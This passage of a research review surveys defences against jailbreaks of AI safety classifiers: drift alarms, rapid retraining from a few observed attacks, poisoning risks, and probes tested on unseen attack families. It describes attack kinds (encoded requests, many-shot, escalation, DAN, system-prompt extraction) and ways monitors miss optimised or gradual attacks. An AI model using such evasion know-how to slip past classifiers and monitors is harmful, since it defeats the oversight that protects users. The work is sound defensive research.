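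### Noticing that traffic has changed

Piet and colleagues could hold the false positive rate at 0.1% because they knew the true label of every prompt. A company with a deployed classifier usually doesn't know the true labels, and it may not notice its error rates rising. Several papers from 2026 study ways to detect change with few or no labels.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes an alarm that monitors the scores a classifier gives to prompts. The alarm compares the latest 100 scores with 100 earlier scores from normal traffic. For each possible score, it calculates the share of each group that falls below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 95% of normal scores are below 0.1 but only 70% of recent ones are, the largest difference is at least 25 percentage points. To set the alarm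 threshold, Leong ran the comparison on 50 streams of normal traffic, recorded the largest difference in each, and chose a value that 97% of them stayed under.

He tested the alarm on four classifiers and five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 new, mostly harmful ones. The alarm went off in every run. In 694 runs (86.8%), it went off only after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. These figures come from a single-author preprint with nineteen corrections to its previous version, although the corrections hardly changed this result.

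A sudden switch from harmless to mostly harmful traffic is much easier to detect than a real campaign. In a simulation where attacks were a steady share of traffic, that share had to reach about 20% before the alarm caught the change 80% of the time. On the hypothetical service, the share is 0.01%. This kind of alarm can also miss attacks that fool the classifier. Leong streamed 22 prompts that an automated method had optimised to fool one of the classifiers, and the alarm on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The classifier had scored most of them as harmless, so its scores changed little.

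Varied harmless traffic causes the opposite error, false alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

After an alarm, Leong's system also resets the classifier's decision threshold. The original threshold comes from 300 labeled examples. For each one, the system calculates how much probability the classifier gave to the wrong label, and it sets a cutoff that about 90% of the examples stay under. For each new prompt, it scores "harmful" and "harmless" the same way and keeps any label that falls under the cutoff. If exactly one label is left, the system uses it, and otherwise it abstains. The aim is to keep the true label for 90% of prompts, a share known as coverage.

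To reset the cutoff without new labels, the system trains a small model to tell the old traffic from the new. The system then gives more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new traffic, and recalculates the cutoff so that 90% of the total weight falls under it.

The reset worked well for only one of the four classifiers. Its coverage of harmful prompts paraphrased by a language model fell from 91% to 39.5%, and the reset raised it to 78.5%. For the other three, coverage fell to between 17.5% and 36.5%, and the reset added at most 1.5 percentage points. The small model had separated old from new traffic perfectly, so all the labelled examples looked equally unlike the new prompts and got the same minimum weight. This is a known problem when thousands of numbers describe each prompt and there are only a few hundred prompts. Leong compressed the descriptions to 32 numbers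 and repeated the test on public jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's open-weight classifier, and from 69% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma. He did not repeat it for the other kinds of shift.

Even these recoveries may be less useful than they look. The labelled examples were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so the test changed the mix of labels as well as the wording. Coverage also counts a prompt as a success when the system abstains by keeping both labels. Leong did not measure how often this happened, so some of the improvement may have come from the system abstaining more often.

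*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses the classifier's internal state as well as its verdicts. It trains one small statistical model to estimate when a "safe" verdict is wrong and another for "unsafe" verdicts, and it raises an alarm when there is a sustained rise in likely errors. The test on Llama Guard 3 gradually added harmful content from ten categories that the small models had not seen. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new content had reached 11.5% of traffic, but it also went off in 14 of 90 runs in which the traffic did not change. A plain comparison of scores, similar to Leong's, also detected the change in all 100 runs, slightly later but with no false alarms.

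The main advantage of this method is therefore in the repair. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent prompts, updates the small models and tests them on another 300, with up to four attempts. In 79 of 100 cases, this brought the models back to within five percentage points of their earlier standard, usually with 600 labels. The updated models caught more harmful content than before in only 44 of those 79 cases, so many of the repairs probably had little damage to fix. When several campaigns followed one another, two of them raised no alarm because the monitor had come to treat the earlier attacks as normal traffic. Without an alarm nobody labelled any prompts, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those campaigns had done harm.

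An overall alarm can also miss a change that affects only a small part of the traffic. Xin, Cai and colleagues (*DriftGuard*, 2026) studied toxic comments on websites, where abuse of a particular group can grow while the language as a whole barely changes. They tracked such abuse separately, along with signs that the classifier was missing more toxic comments. They then retrained it mainly on likely misses, plus some harmless comments that it tended to flag. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset. They had true labels throughout for counting misses and choosing training examples, whereas a live moderation system would get many of those labels late or not at all.

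### Updating a filter in production

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used live traffic to update its commercial filter since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The system measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. It keeps conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours, and groups them by similarity. Reviewers see a group only when it reaches 30 members, and decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

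Sangfor uses this mainly to find new harmful subjects, such as requests for help with gambling. It considers automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so its staff collect them from customers, internal red teaming, research papers and security forums. After a person confirms a threat, the system generates training examples, retrains the filter and tests it. Handling a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, down from 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

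The human check is meant to stop attackers from poisoning the filter by feeding examples straight into training. Sangfor also trains each new version from the same base model instead of the previous version, so a bad update doesn't affect later versions once the company discards it.

The researchers compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains its filter only when a detector flags prompts as abnormal. False claims about physical harm and about territorial sovereignty look like ordinary text, so the detector flagged neither subject and the filter never adapted. On the sovereignty claims, AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Sangfor's filter scored 21.6 before its update and 99.0 after. The comparison somewhat favours Sangfor, since the company chose the threats and built the tests from its own traffic.

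Fifteen new threats needed an update between April and June 2026. That is a faster pace than the slow drift in the 2023 jailbreak data would suggest, although Sangfor's count includes new harmful subjects as well as jailbreaks. The system handled 14 of them without further help. It failed twice on the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote its training examples were weak in that language. Sangfor's staff had to take over.

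## RapidResponseBench: retraining a filter on a few observed attacks

Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique before they update their filter, and self-training works only if the detector already partly recognises the attack. A developer that has just received a bug report may have a single example of an attack its filter misses completely. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from so few examples.

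The researchers, from Anthropic, New York University and the MATS research training programme, were pessimistic about permanent defences. Attackers had publicly broken one of the strongest defences of the time within hours of its release, and a decade of research on protecting image-recognition systems from deliberately misleading images had brought little progress. The researchers proposed that developers expect some jailbreaks to get through, watch for them, and block each whole class of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. To measure how well this works, they built a public benchmark, RapidResponseBench.

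### The attacks and the test sets

The system under attack consists of a language model that answers prompts and an input classifier that reads each prompt first. For the language model, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. They put Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, in front of each. The team did not test output classifiers, because an input classifier adds little delay and lets users see an answer while the model is still writing it.

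The benchmark contains six kinds of automated attack. Each has an ordinary version that the defence can learn from and an altered version that is held back until the test.

| Kind of attack | What changes in the altered version |
|---|---|
| A second language model rewrites the request until it works | Disguised wording |
| A harmful request inside an innocent-looking task | A different task |
| An instruction to relax the rules | A second instruction that pushes towards an answer |
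| A long series of examples of a model complying | A longer series |
| A conversation that escalates gradually | Encoded messages |
| A request in code | A different code |

The training examples and the in-distribution test use the ordinary versions of the attacks, and the out-of-distribution test uses the altered versions. For each of these three sets, the team drew 100 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. The sets share no requests, so a filter can't score well by memorising them. Depending on the run, the team gave the defence between one and 25 successful attacks of each kind. They used a separate 70-billion-parameter classifier to judge from the answers which attacks had succeeded. To measure the effect on honest users, they also sent harmless messages from WildChat and counted refusals.

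The attack that uses a long series of examples never worked on GPT-4o, so the team dropped it for that model. Llama Guard 2 blocked the plain version every time, so the team had to modify the attack to get it past the filter. The modification worked because Llama Guard 2 is itself a language model and shares some weaknesses with the models it protects.

### Turning one example into a thousand

A classifier usually needs thousands of examples, so all five defences in the benchmark use proliferation, which generates new jailbreaks from each observed one. The team had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 summarise the observed jailbreak's strategy and then write a new jailbreak that applied it to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack, spread evenly across many requests. For example, a jailbreak that asked for help with identity theft became a set of jailbreaks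 about hacking, explosives and other subjects. Because they all use the same trick, a classifier trained on the set should learn to recognise it.

Automated red teaming also uses a language model to write attacks, but it is meant to find new and varied ones, while proliferation produces close variants of an attack that somebody has already used.

The model's variants were uneven in quality. One was meant to be a request for a bomb recipe but came out as a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. Another, written in code, decoded into a muddled question about secure access to a network. The training sets contained about 5,000 attacks for GPT-4o and 6,000 for the other models, roughly the number of attempts. The team therefore probably left such failures in, labelled as jailbreaks. Mislabelled examples like these teach a filter to block harmless text.

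### Five ways to use the examples

The most successful defence was to fine-tune the input classifier, Llama Guard 2. The team trained it further, in a single pass, on the observed jailbreaks and their variants, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts. To save computation, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. They then set the blocking threshold so that the system refused the same share of harmless training prompts as before. Any improvement therefore had to come from telling attacks and harmless prompts apart more accurately, rather than from blocking more of everything.

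The simplest defence used regular expressions, which are text patterns that can match, for example, any message in which one phrase appears shortly before another. For each jailbreak and variant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five tries to write a pattern that matched the attack but none of a set of harmless prompts. The filter blocks a message if any pattern matches. Patterns run quickly, and a person can read one to see why it blocked a message, but each added pattern increases the risk of blocking harmless messages.

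Another defence used embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The team converted all the attacks and about 6,000 harmless prompts into embeddings and used them to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of numbers. They gave each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack to discourage false alarms. Training takes very little computing power, but the model can only use information that the embeddings keep.

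The team also tried showing the classifier examples instead of retraining it. For each message, the system finds the five most similar attacks in its collection and adds them to the classifier's prompt for comparison. A developer can update this defence without training, by adding an attack to the collection. However, the classifier has to read five extra texts with every message, which takes more computing time.

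The last defence adds a short reminder of the answering model's principles to the user's prompt instead of blocking it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a reminder for each known attack and revised it up to five times, until it stopped the attack without making the model refuse a comparable harmless request. For a new message, the system picks the reminder written for the most similar known attack.

### How well each defence worked

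With one observed example of each kind of attack, the fine-tuned classifier cut the average success rate of known attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%. If both types had succeeded equally often against the original system, altered attacks would succeed about sixteen times as often as known ones against the retrained system.

| Defence | Known attacks, one example of each kind | Altered attacks | Benefit of generating more variants |
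|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 99.6% fewer successes | 93.6% fewer successes | Very large |
| Text patterns | More than 15-fold cut | Much weaker than on known attacks | Success rate roughly halved |
| Classifier on embeddings | Smaller cut | Much weaker than on known attacks | Success rate roughly halved |
| Retrieved examples | Smaller cut | Held up fairly well | Smaller than for fine-tuning |
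| Added reminder | Smaller cut | Sometimes better than on known attacks | Hardly any |

The text patterns probably did well on known attacks because automated attacks of one kind share a lot of wording, so a pattern that matches one often matches others. The patterns miss more of the altered attacks because their wording is different. A developer could still use patterns as a stopgap for a jailbreak that people are copying word for word. The reminder's results on altered attacks are also plausible, because it tells the model to think about what the user wants, and an attacker who changes the disguise still wants the same thing.

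All five defences caused more refusals of harmless messages, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, but they caution that Meta had probably not trained Llama Guard 2 on WildChat, so some of fine-tuning's advantage may come from the filter learning WildChat's style of message. A developer whose filter was already trained on its own traffic would gain less.

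The success figures are averages over three models and six kinds of attack, so a good average could hide one kind of attack that the filter handled badly. The figures also depend on a 70-billion-parameter classifier that judged whether each answer was harmful, which isn't quite the same as whether it would have been useful to a criminal.

### More examples, better writers or more variants

Most of the defences improved when given more real examples of each attack. But the team wanted to know how far a developer can get with one example, which is often all that is available, so in further tests it varied the proliferation instead of the number of real examples.

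The number of variants mattered most. When the fine-tuned classifier trained on one real example of each kind of attack and no variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the known and altered sets. With 1,000 attempted variants of each kind, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The team repeated examples where there were fewer variants to keep the amount of training data equal, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training.

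If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker facing a 12% success rate would have an even chance of getting through after five or six tries. At 1.3%, the same chance would take about 53 tries, which would give account monitoring far more attempts to detect.

The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less than the number of variants. The team compared models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, but the improvement was uneven, and the other defences hardly benefited. A more capable model doesn't necessarily write better variants, because it may refuse to write jailbreaks or write ones that are too similar. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably generate more variants before paying for a stronger model. The team stopped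 at 1,000 attempts per kind of jailbreak, so it is unclear when more variants stop helping.

### What the test left out

Every altered attack in the out-of-distribution set belongs to a kind the filter had already seen. The coded attacks, for example, use a different code from the coded attacks the filter learned from. The 15-fold cut therefore measures protection against modified versions of known jailbreaks, and the benchmark does not test the filter on new kinds.

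The test attacks also did not adapt to the defence, because the team generated them in advance with automated methods. A real attacker who gets blocked will study what the new filter blocks and try something else. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how a developer's rapid response works might design attacks around it.

Another gap is that the benchmark's harmless messages probably include few that look like attacks. They come from WildChat and had passed through two filters for inappropriate content, and most people don't write in code or wrap their questions in several layers of instructions. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the filter learned to recognise harmful requests in encoded text or just to block all encoded text. The WildTeaming model trained only on harmful requests made this mistake. Peng's training set included harmless prompts, but only ordinary ones. A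 filter that scores very well on WildChat could still block a student who asks about a cipher for a history project.

Anthropic's own trial of proliferation, described in the first section, was closer to real conditions because people wrote the attacks. It cut successful attacks about 20-fold, which would leave 24 of 500. That is much closer to the benchmark's result for altered attacks than for known ones, probably because human red teamers keep changing their methods. The trial also revealed extra false alarms on difficult biology questions, which the benchmark could not have detected because it checked for false alarms only on ordinary chat messages.

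### When a fast repair is fast enough

A filter that learns from observed attacks always lets some through first, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm they can do before the filter is retrained. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage. A developer can't rely on rapid response alone if a single answer could cause serious harm. They add that people may try a new jailbreak on mild requests, such as getting a model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous, which would give the developer time to react.

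The argument fits biological weapons fairly well if Anthropic is right that an amateur would need sustained help. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working after three days would get only part of that help. Anthropic says it isn't certain of this, since someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because one working piece of attack code can do immediate damage.

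Rapid response also requires the developer to notice the jailbreak. The benchmark gives the defence successful attacks to start from, on the assumption that a developer can identify harmful answers after sending them by running a slower check on its logs. In practice, noticing the jailbreak is often the hardest step. A developer that relies on bug bounties and outside reports sees mainly what well-meaning people find. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and think monitoring works best if most people who discover jailbreaks are benevolent and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

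### Use in production at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Peng's paper as part of its case that jailbreaks can be fixed quickly. The document accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under stricter rules for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. These rules require the company to show that it will find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in the risk of catastrophe.

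Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against new jailbreaks "within days to weeks". It reports that proliferation substantially reduces the success of jailbreaks that resemble the training examples, and of others "to a lesser degree". The company also planned to use its bug bounty to measure how quickly it could fix real jailbreaks.

Anthropic's account changed somewhat in a February 2026 risk report. Anthropic still listed rapid response among its protections, but it had given less priority to offline monitoring because the results had not been "actionable enough to prioritize". The report instead describes a more direct way to get examples, in which approved bounty hunters get free access to a model on a separate channel where Anthropic can watch their attempts and train on them.

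This is a retreat from the approach in the 2024 paper, in which monitoring finds the jailbreaks that attackers are using. Bounty hunters all work on the same eight biology questions, so their attacks may be less varied than those of people pursuing their own aims. Proliferation can make up for the narrow range of subjects by applying a trick to new requests, but it can't supply a trick that no bounty hunter has used. Anthropic still lists offline monitoring as one of the layers around Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, and says those classifiers may change with experience, as they did after the bypass reported in June 2026.

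Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, with testing the company's assumptions about rapid response and identifying where it needed more evidence.

### Updating the same filter again and again

RapidResponseBench updates each filter once, on all six kinds of attack together. A deployed filter has to learn new attacks one after another, and a model trained on new data often forgets some of what it learned earlier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested repeated updates on the filter that Sangfor later compared with its own.

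The test used ten known jailbreak methods, including DAN and several based on codes. The system recognised 96% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. After a median of two updates, it blocked all attacks of the kind it was learning. Llama Guard took about twice as long under the same training. On its earlier data, the updated filter scored 85% on F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Llama Guard scored 80%, having lost more of its earlier ability through updating.

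The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter had just trained on that method. An F1 of 85% on a test set is also weak evidence about live traffic, where attacks are much rarer. The jailbreaks were old and mostly looked strange, so they were easier to recognise as unfamiliar than the ordinary-looking messages in Sangfor's comparison.

Sangfor's own system improves on simple proliferation mainly in how it writes training data. Peng's team had one model write each new jailbreak from start to finish, so it sometimes lost the harmful request. In Sangfor's system, as Ming and colleagues describe it, a model first works out general rules from the examples for rewriting vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. It then applies combinations of those rules to requests already labelled harmful or harmless, and each rewritten request keeps its label.

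The method also addresses the student's cipher question. Half of the roughly 4,000 samples in each round are harmless, and when the filter is learning a new jailbreak technique, these use the same disguise as the attacks. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless samples must also come close to the boundary of what the filter should allow. When the filter is learning a new harmful subject instead, all the harmless samples must concern that subject. For gambling, they include text that discourages it. The harmless samples serve the same purpose as WildTeaming's harmless questions in jailbreak style.

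Sangfor uses three language models to write the samples, partly for variety and partly because a single model refuses too many requests. This fits Peng's finding that variety matters more than the strength of the model.

Before training, the system runs the current filter on the new samples and changes the mix to concentrate on the filter's mistakes. A filter tends to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat. It may block nearly everything on the subject or let nearly everything through. An evenly balanced batch would correct this less well. When the researchers reversed the adjustment as a test, the updated filter got worse.

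### Protecting the retraining process

A system that learns from attacks trains on text that attackers wrote. *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 paper, found that such text can corrupt the kind of retraining pipeline that Peng and colleagues proposed. A developer can respond by screening the training data and testing each new filter before release.

Screening can start with individual samples. At Sangfor, one check confirms that each sample has the right format and another that its label is correct. Labels are hard to check near the boundary, where a harmful and a harmless request may differ only in purpose. Ming and colleagues found that a general instruction to look for harm was too crude for this, so the system writes more specific criteria for each new threat and saves them for reuse. For gambling, the criteria separate instructions for gambling from academic discussion and warnings. Samples that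 fail go back to the generating model for another attempt.

A batch can have problems even when every sample is labeled correctly. For example, it might cover only two kinds of harm, and a filter trained on it would learn to recognize the new trick only for those two. Sangfor therefore requires examples of a new technique to cover all ten of its harm categories, and it checks the proportion of difficult harmless samples. If a batch falls short, the system generates what is missing. These checks are mainly meant to ensure quality, but they also limit how much bad samples can distort the training set. The models that write the samples could share blind spots with the models that check them, so a developer should also have people read a random selection.

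Testing the finished filter requires held-out data, which the filter never saw in training. This data should come from outside the retraining pipeline, because test data from the pipeline could carry the same errors as the training data. Anthropic built one such test for the classifiers it released with Claude Opus 4 by disguising 25 harmful biology questions with many known jailbreak techniques, which produced about 10,000 examples. The release candidate blocked either the prompt or the resulting answer in 99.7% of cases.

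This kind of test shows that a new filter still catches known attacks, but it would not reveal that the filter had begun to block certain kinds of harmless requests. To detect that, a developer needs a large and varied set of harmless messages and should compare the old and new filters on each group separately, since the overall false positive rate can stay almost the same while one group of users loses access. If 1% of harmless messages concern a particular subject and the new filter blocks all of them, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. For a subject that makes up 0.01% of messages, the rate would rise by 0.01 points, too little to notice without looking at the subject separately.

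Held-out tests can also miss attacks that nobody has included in them. Anthropic therefore runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers, in which outsiders attack the new system with any method they like. A bounty takes longer than an automated test, so a developer responding to an already public jailbreak may have to release the fix first and run the bounty afterwards.

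## How well detectors recognise families of attack they were not trained on

Developers and researchers often report that a filter stopped "unseen" attacks, but an attack can be unseen in four different ways. It can be a rewording of a known jailbreak, such as the same role-play story with new characters. It can combine known ideas in a new way, such as a role-play story that escalates over several messages, when the filter was trained on role-play and escalation separately. It can belong to a new family, based on an idea that isn't in the training data. Or an attacker can design it specifically against the defence under test, after studying what it blocks.

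Defences often do well against rewordings and new combinations of attacks they were trained on. Fine-tuning cut the success of altered attacks about 15-fold in RapidResponseBench, and the fully trained WildTeaming model stopped almost all new combinations of known tactics. They can be much weaker against attacks that differ more from their training data. DAN prompts, which came from another source, got past the WildTeaming model about eight times as often as the new combinations did. Piet and colleagues' detector, which was retrained weekly, missed most of the successful prompts from two automated attack methods outside its own traffic.

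Researchers differ on where a rewording ends and a new family begins. Peng and colleagues treated a switch from one code to another as a change within one kind of attack, while others count each code as a separate method. A test that withholds one method but leaves its close relatives in the training data is much easier than one that withholds them all.

### Probes and the search for a shared signature

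A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state instead of its text. As the model processes a prompt, each layer represents each word as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The model calculates the activations anyway, so a probe needs very little extra computation. Google has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

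Several researchers had suggested that all successful jailbreaks change a model's activations in a similar way, whatever form the attack takes. If so, a probe trained on known attacks should also detect future ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop.

The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which gave 10,800 prompts including the plain requests. They sent the prompts to five open-weight models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and an automated judge decided whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. They then trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would be right 50% of the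 time.

In the first test, the training and test data included all the methods. In the second, the researchers took the most successful methods, withheld one at a time from training, and tested the probe on it. The table shows the accuracy of the linear probes.

| Model | Methods in the training data | Withheld methods, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% |
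| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 41% |

On Gemma and Qwen, the probes did worse than guessing, so the patterns they had learned from other methods tended to point to the wrong answer on the withheld one. More complex probes, which can find patterns that a weighted sum misses, did about as well overall as the simpler ones, averaging between 48% and 76% on withheld methods.

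Probes trained on most jailbreak methods varied a lot in how well they recognised a method withheld from training. On both Llama models, the linear probes were over 80% accurate on more than a third of the withheld methods, while on Qwen they reached that level on none. The test was fairly easy, because the withheld methods used the same 300 requests as the others, and some had close relatives in the training data. The results are therefore evidence against a signature that all jailbreaks share and that probes can find.

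The amount of training data doesn't explain well why the probes transferred better on some models than on others. On most of the models, few attacks succeeded, so balancing successes and failures left only about 900 training examples for Gemma, compared with about 4,600 for Ministral, where the probes transferred best. But the probes for Llama 3.2 had the fewest examples, about 800, and transferred second best. Ministral was the only model without explicit safety training, so jailbreaks may succeed on it for simpler reasons.

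Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a universal signature may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect. Their probes also had a harder task than a filter does, because they had to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would work, while a filter has to recognise the attempt. Jailbreak attempts could share features even if no shared feature predicts which ones succeed.

When the researchers used the more complex probes to push the models' activations away from the patterns associated with successful jailbreaks, the share of plain harmful requests that the models answered fell from 21% to 4.8%. This suggests that, at least for the attacks they were trained on, the probes detected features that influence the answer, even though those features differ between attacks.

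### Withholding whole collections and categories

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, which is closer to what a filter does. He gathered 18 public datasets with a total of 105,000 prompts, slightly under half of them malicious, and trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B. He withheld one whole dataset at a time for testing, whereas researchers usually mix such datasets and set aside a random part.

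The probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 with the usual method. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld whole datasets from training. The probe then ranked a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong order about 9% of the time, up from 0.4%. AUC fell by a similar or larger amount for three other models.

Fomin then withheld whole categories from training. Detection of plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset withheld to 44.6% with the whole category withheld, while detection of jailbreaks hardly changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%. The jailbreak result may not show transfer to an unseen family, because several mixed datasets in the benchmark also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in the training data. The probe was also far from ready for use. At its default threshold, it flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts,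 which would be about 680,000 a day on the hypothetical service from the first section.

The probe probably did so well in the usual test because it had learned to recognise the datasets. Six of them contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising a prompt's source was often enough to give the right answer. A separate classifier identified the source from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving smaller datasets more weight, and none closed the gap.

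In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes learn from plain harmful requests. They replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes that had scored at least 98% on the original data recognised only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the altered requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had apparently learned how people phrase harmful requests in those datasets. A much simpler classifier that counts words did almost as well as the probes on familiar data.

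The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two collections they were not trained on. This test was harsher than most developers' conditions because each probe was trained on only one collection. But a developer can have the same problem if all its captured jailbreaks come from one bug bounty. The filter may learn the bounty's questions and the contestants' writing habits, then miss the same trick when someone else words it differently.

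To test probes on unfamiliar attacks, Kramár and colleagues at Google trained them for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts and some conversations, and kept existing jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks for the final test only. Better probe designs helped with long prompts, but the researchers report that jailbreaks and long conversations remained partly unsolved. They found that a full language model handles unfamiliar prompts better because of its broader knowledge, but costs far more to run. They therefore sent a prompt to the language model only when the probe's result was inconclusive. This combination used the language model on fewer than 10% of prompts and missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

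Testing a finished guard model against only one family of attack can also make it look much stronger than it is. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a 2026 study, tested a guard model with 8 billion parameters against two kinds of automated attack. The first got past it in 3% of attempts and the second in 19%, even though the first typically tried 720 candidate prompts per request and the second only 24. Of the 64 attempts that succeeded with at least one method, three succeeded with both.

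### Defences that did generalise

The most encouraging results come from defences that focus on the attacker's goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to make a model reveal its hidden system prompt. The researchers used four families of these attacks and trained the detector four times, each time withholding one family for testing. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks and flagged no harmless prompts.

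This is near-perfect transfer on a narrow task. All four families have the same goal, so the detector could learn to recognise that goal however the attacker pursues it. Each test also had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so even a test with no false alarms is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30,000 wrongly blocked requests a day on the hypothetical service.

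Jailbreaks have many more goals, but one defence also generalised well to jailbreaks it was not trained on. The method in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on. When the method was trained on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and automatically optimised jailbreaks, the model rejected 96.58% of attacks. When the method was trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, the model rejected 96.44%. It refused harmless prompts about equally often in both cases.

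Training on plain requests was much less effective in WildTeaming, where it helped the model only a little against new jailbreaks. WildTeaming's test attacks combined thousands of tactics from real conversations, so they were probably more varied. *AttentionSwitch* may also work mainly by strengthening refusals the model has already learned, whereas WildTeaming started with a model trained without safety data.

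Another option is to train a detector without any attacks, so that every family is new to it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. Their detector compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known harmless prompts. A harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts throughout the model, while a jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards the harmless ones in later layers. The detector learns the normal path from harmless prompts and flags prompts that follow a different one.

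On Llama 2 7B, the detector's average AUC over ten kinds of jailbreak was 0.94. It caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. This is some evidence that different kinds of jailbreak attempt share a signature, though Kirch found evidence against a shared signature of success. But with a 5% false positive rate, blocking every flagged prompt would stop about 500,000 harmless requests a day on the hypothetical service, so a developer could use this detector only to choose prompts for a closer check.

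### Recognising that a family is new

A filter that misses a new family may still give the developer a sign that an attack is unfamiliar. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built an alarm for this purpose, which monitors a stream of attack prompts and tests whether any known attack method could explain them.

For each prompt, the system measures how far the activations are from the typical activations of each known method. It converts each distance into a p-value, which is roughly the share of that method's examples that are at least as far away. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from that method. The system averages this evidence over the last ten prompts, separately for each known method, and raises an alarm if even the best-fitting method fits poorly three times in a row. A switch from one known method to another should therefore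 not trigger an alarm, except briefly while the last ten prompts include both.

The alarm detected 45.8% of unseen sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but earlier attacks can affect its output long after they end. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. Adding either version to an existing detector caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

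A short window works well for sources that are very different from all the known ones, but a new method that closely resembles a known one is harder to notice. This may not matter much if the existing filter blocks the similar method anyway. Using the alarm in practice is also difficult because the stream in the study contains only attacks, usually from one source at a time, while a real service receives many attackers' prompts mixed with millions of harmless ones. The alarm would probably work best on prompts from a single suspicious account. If it goes off, staff have a reason to look for examples and begin a rapid response.

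### Judging the answer instead of the request

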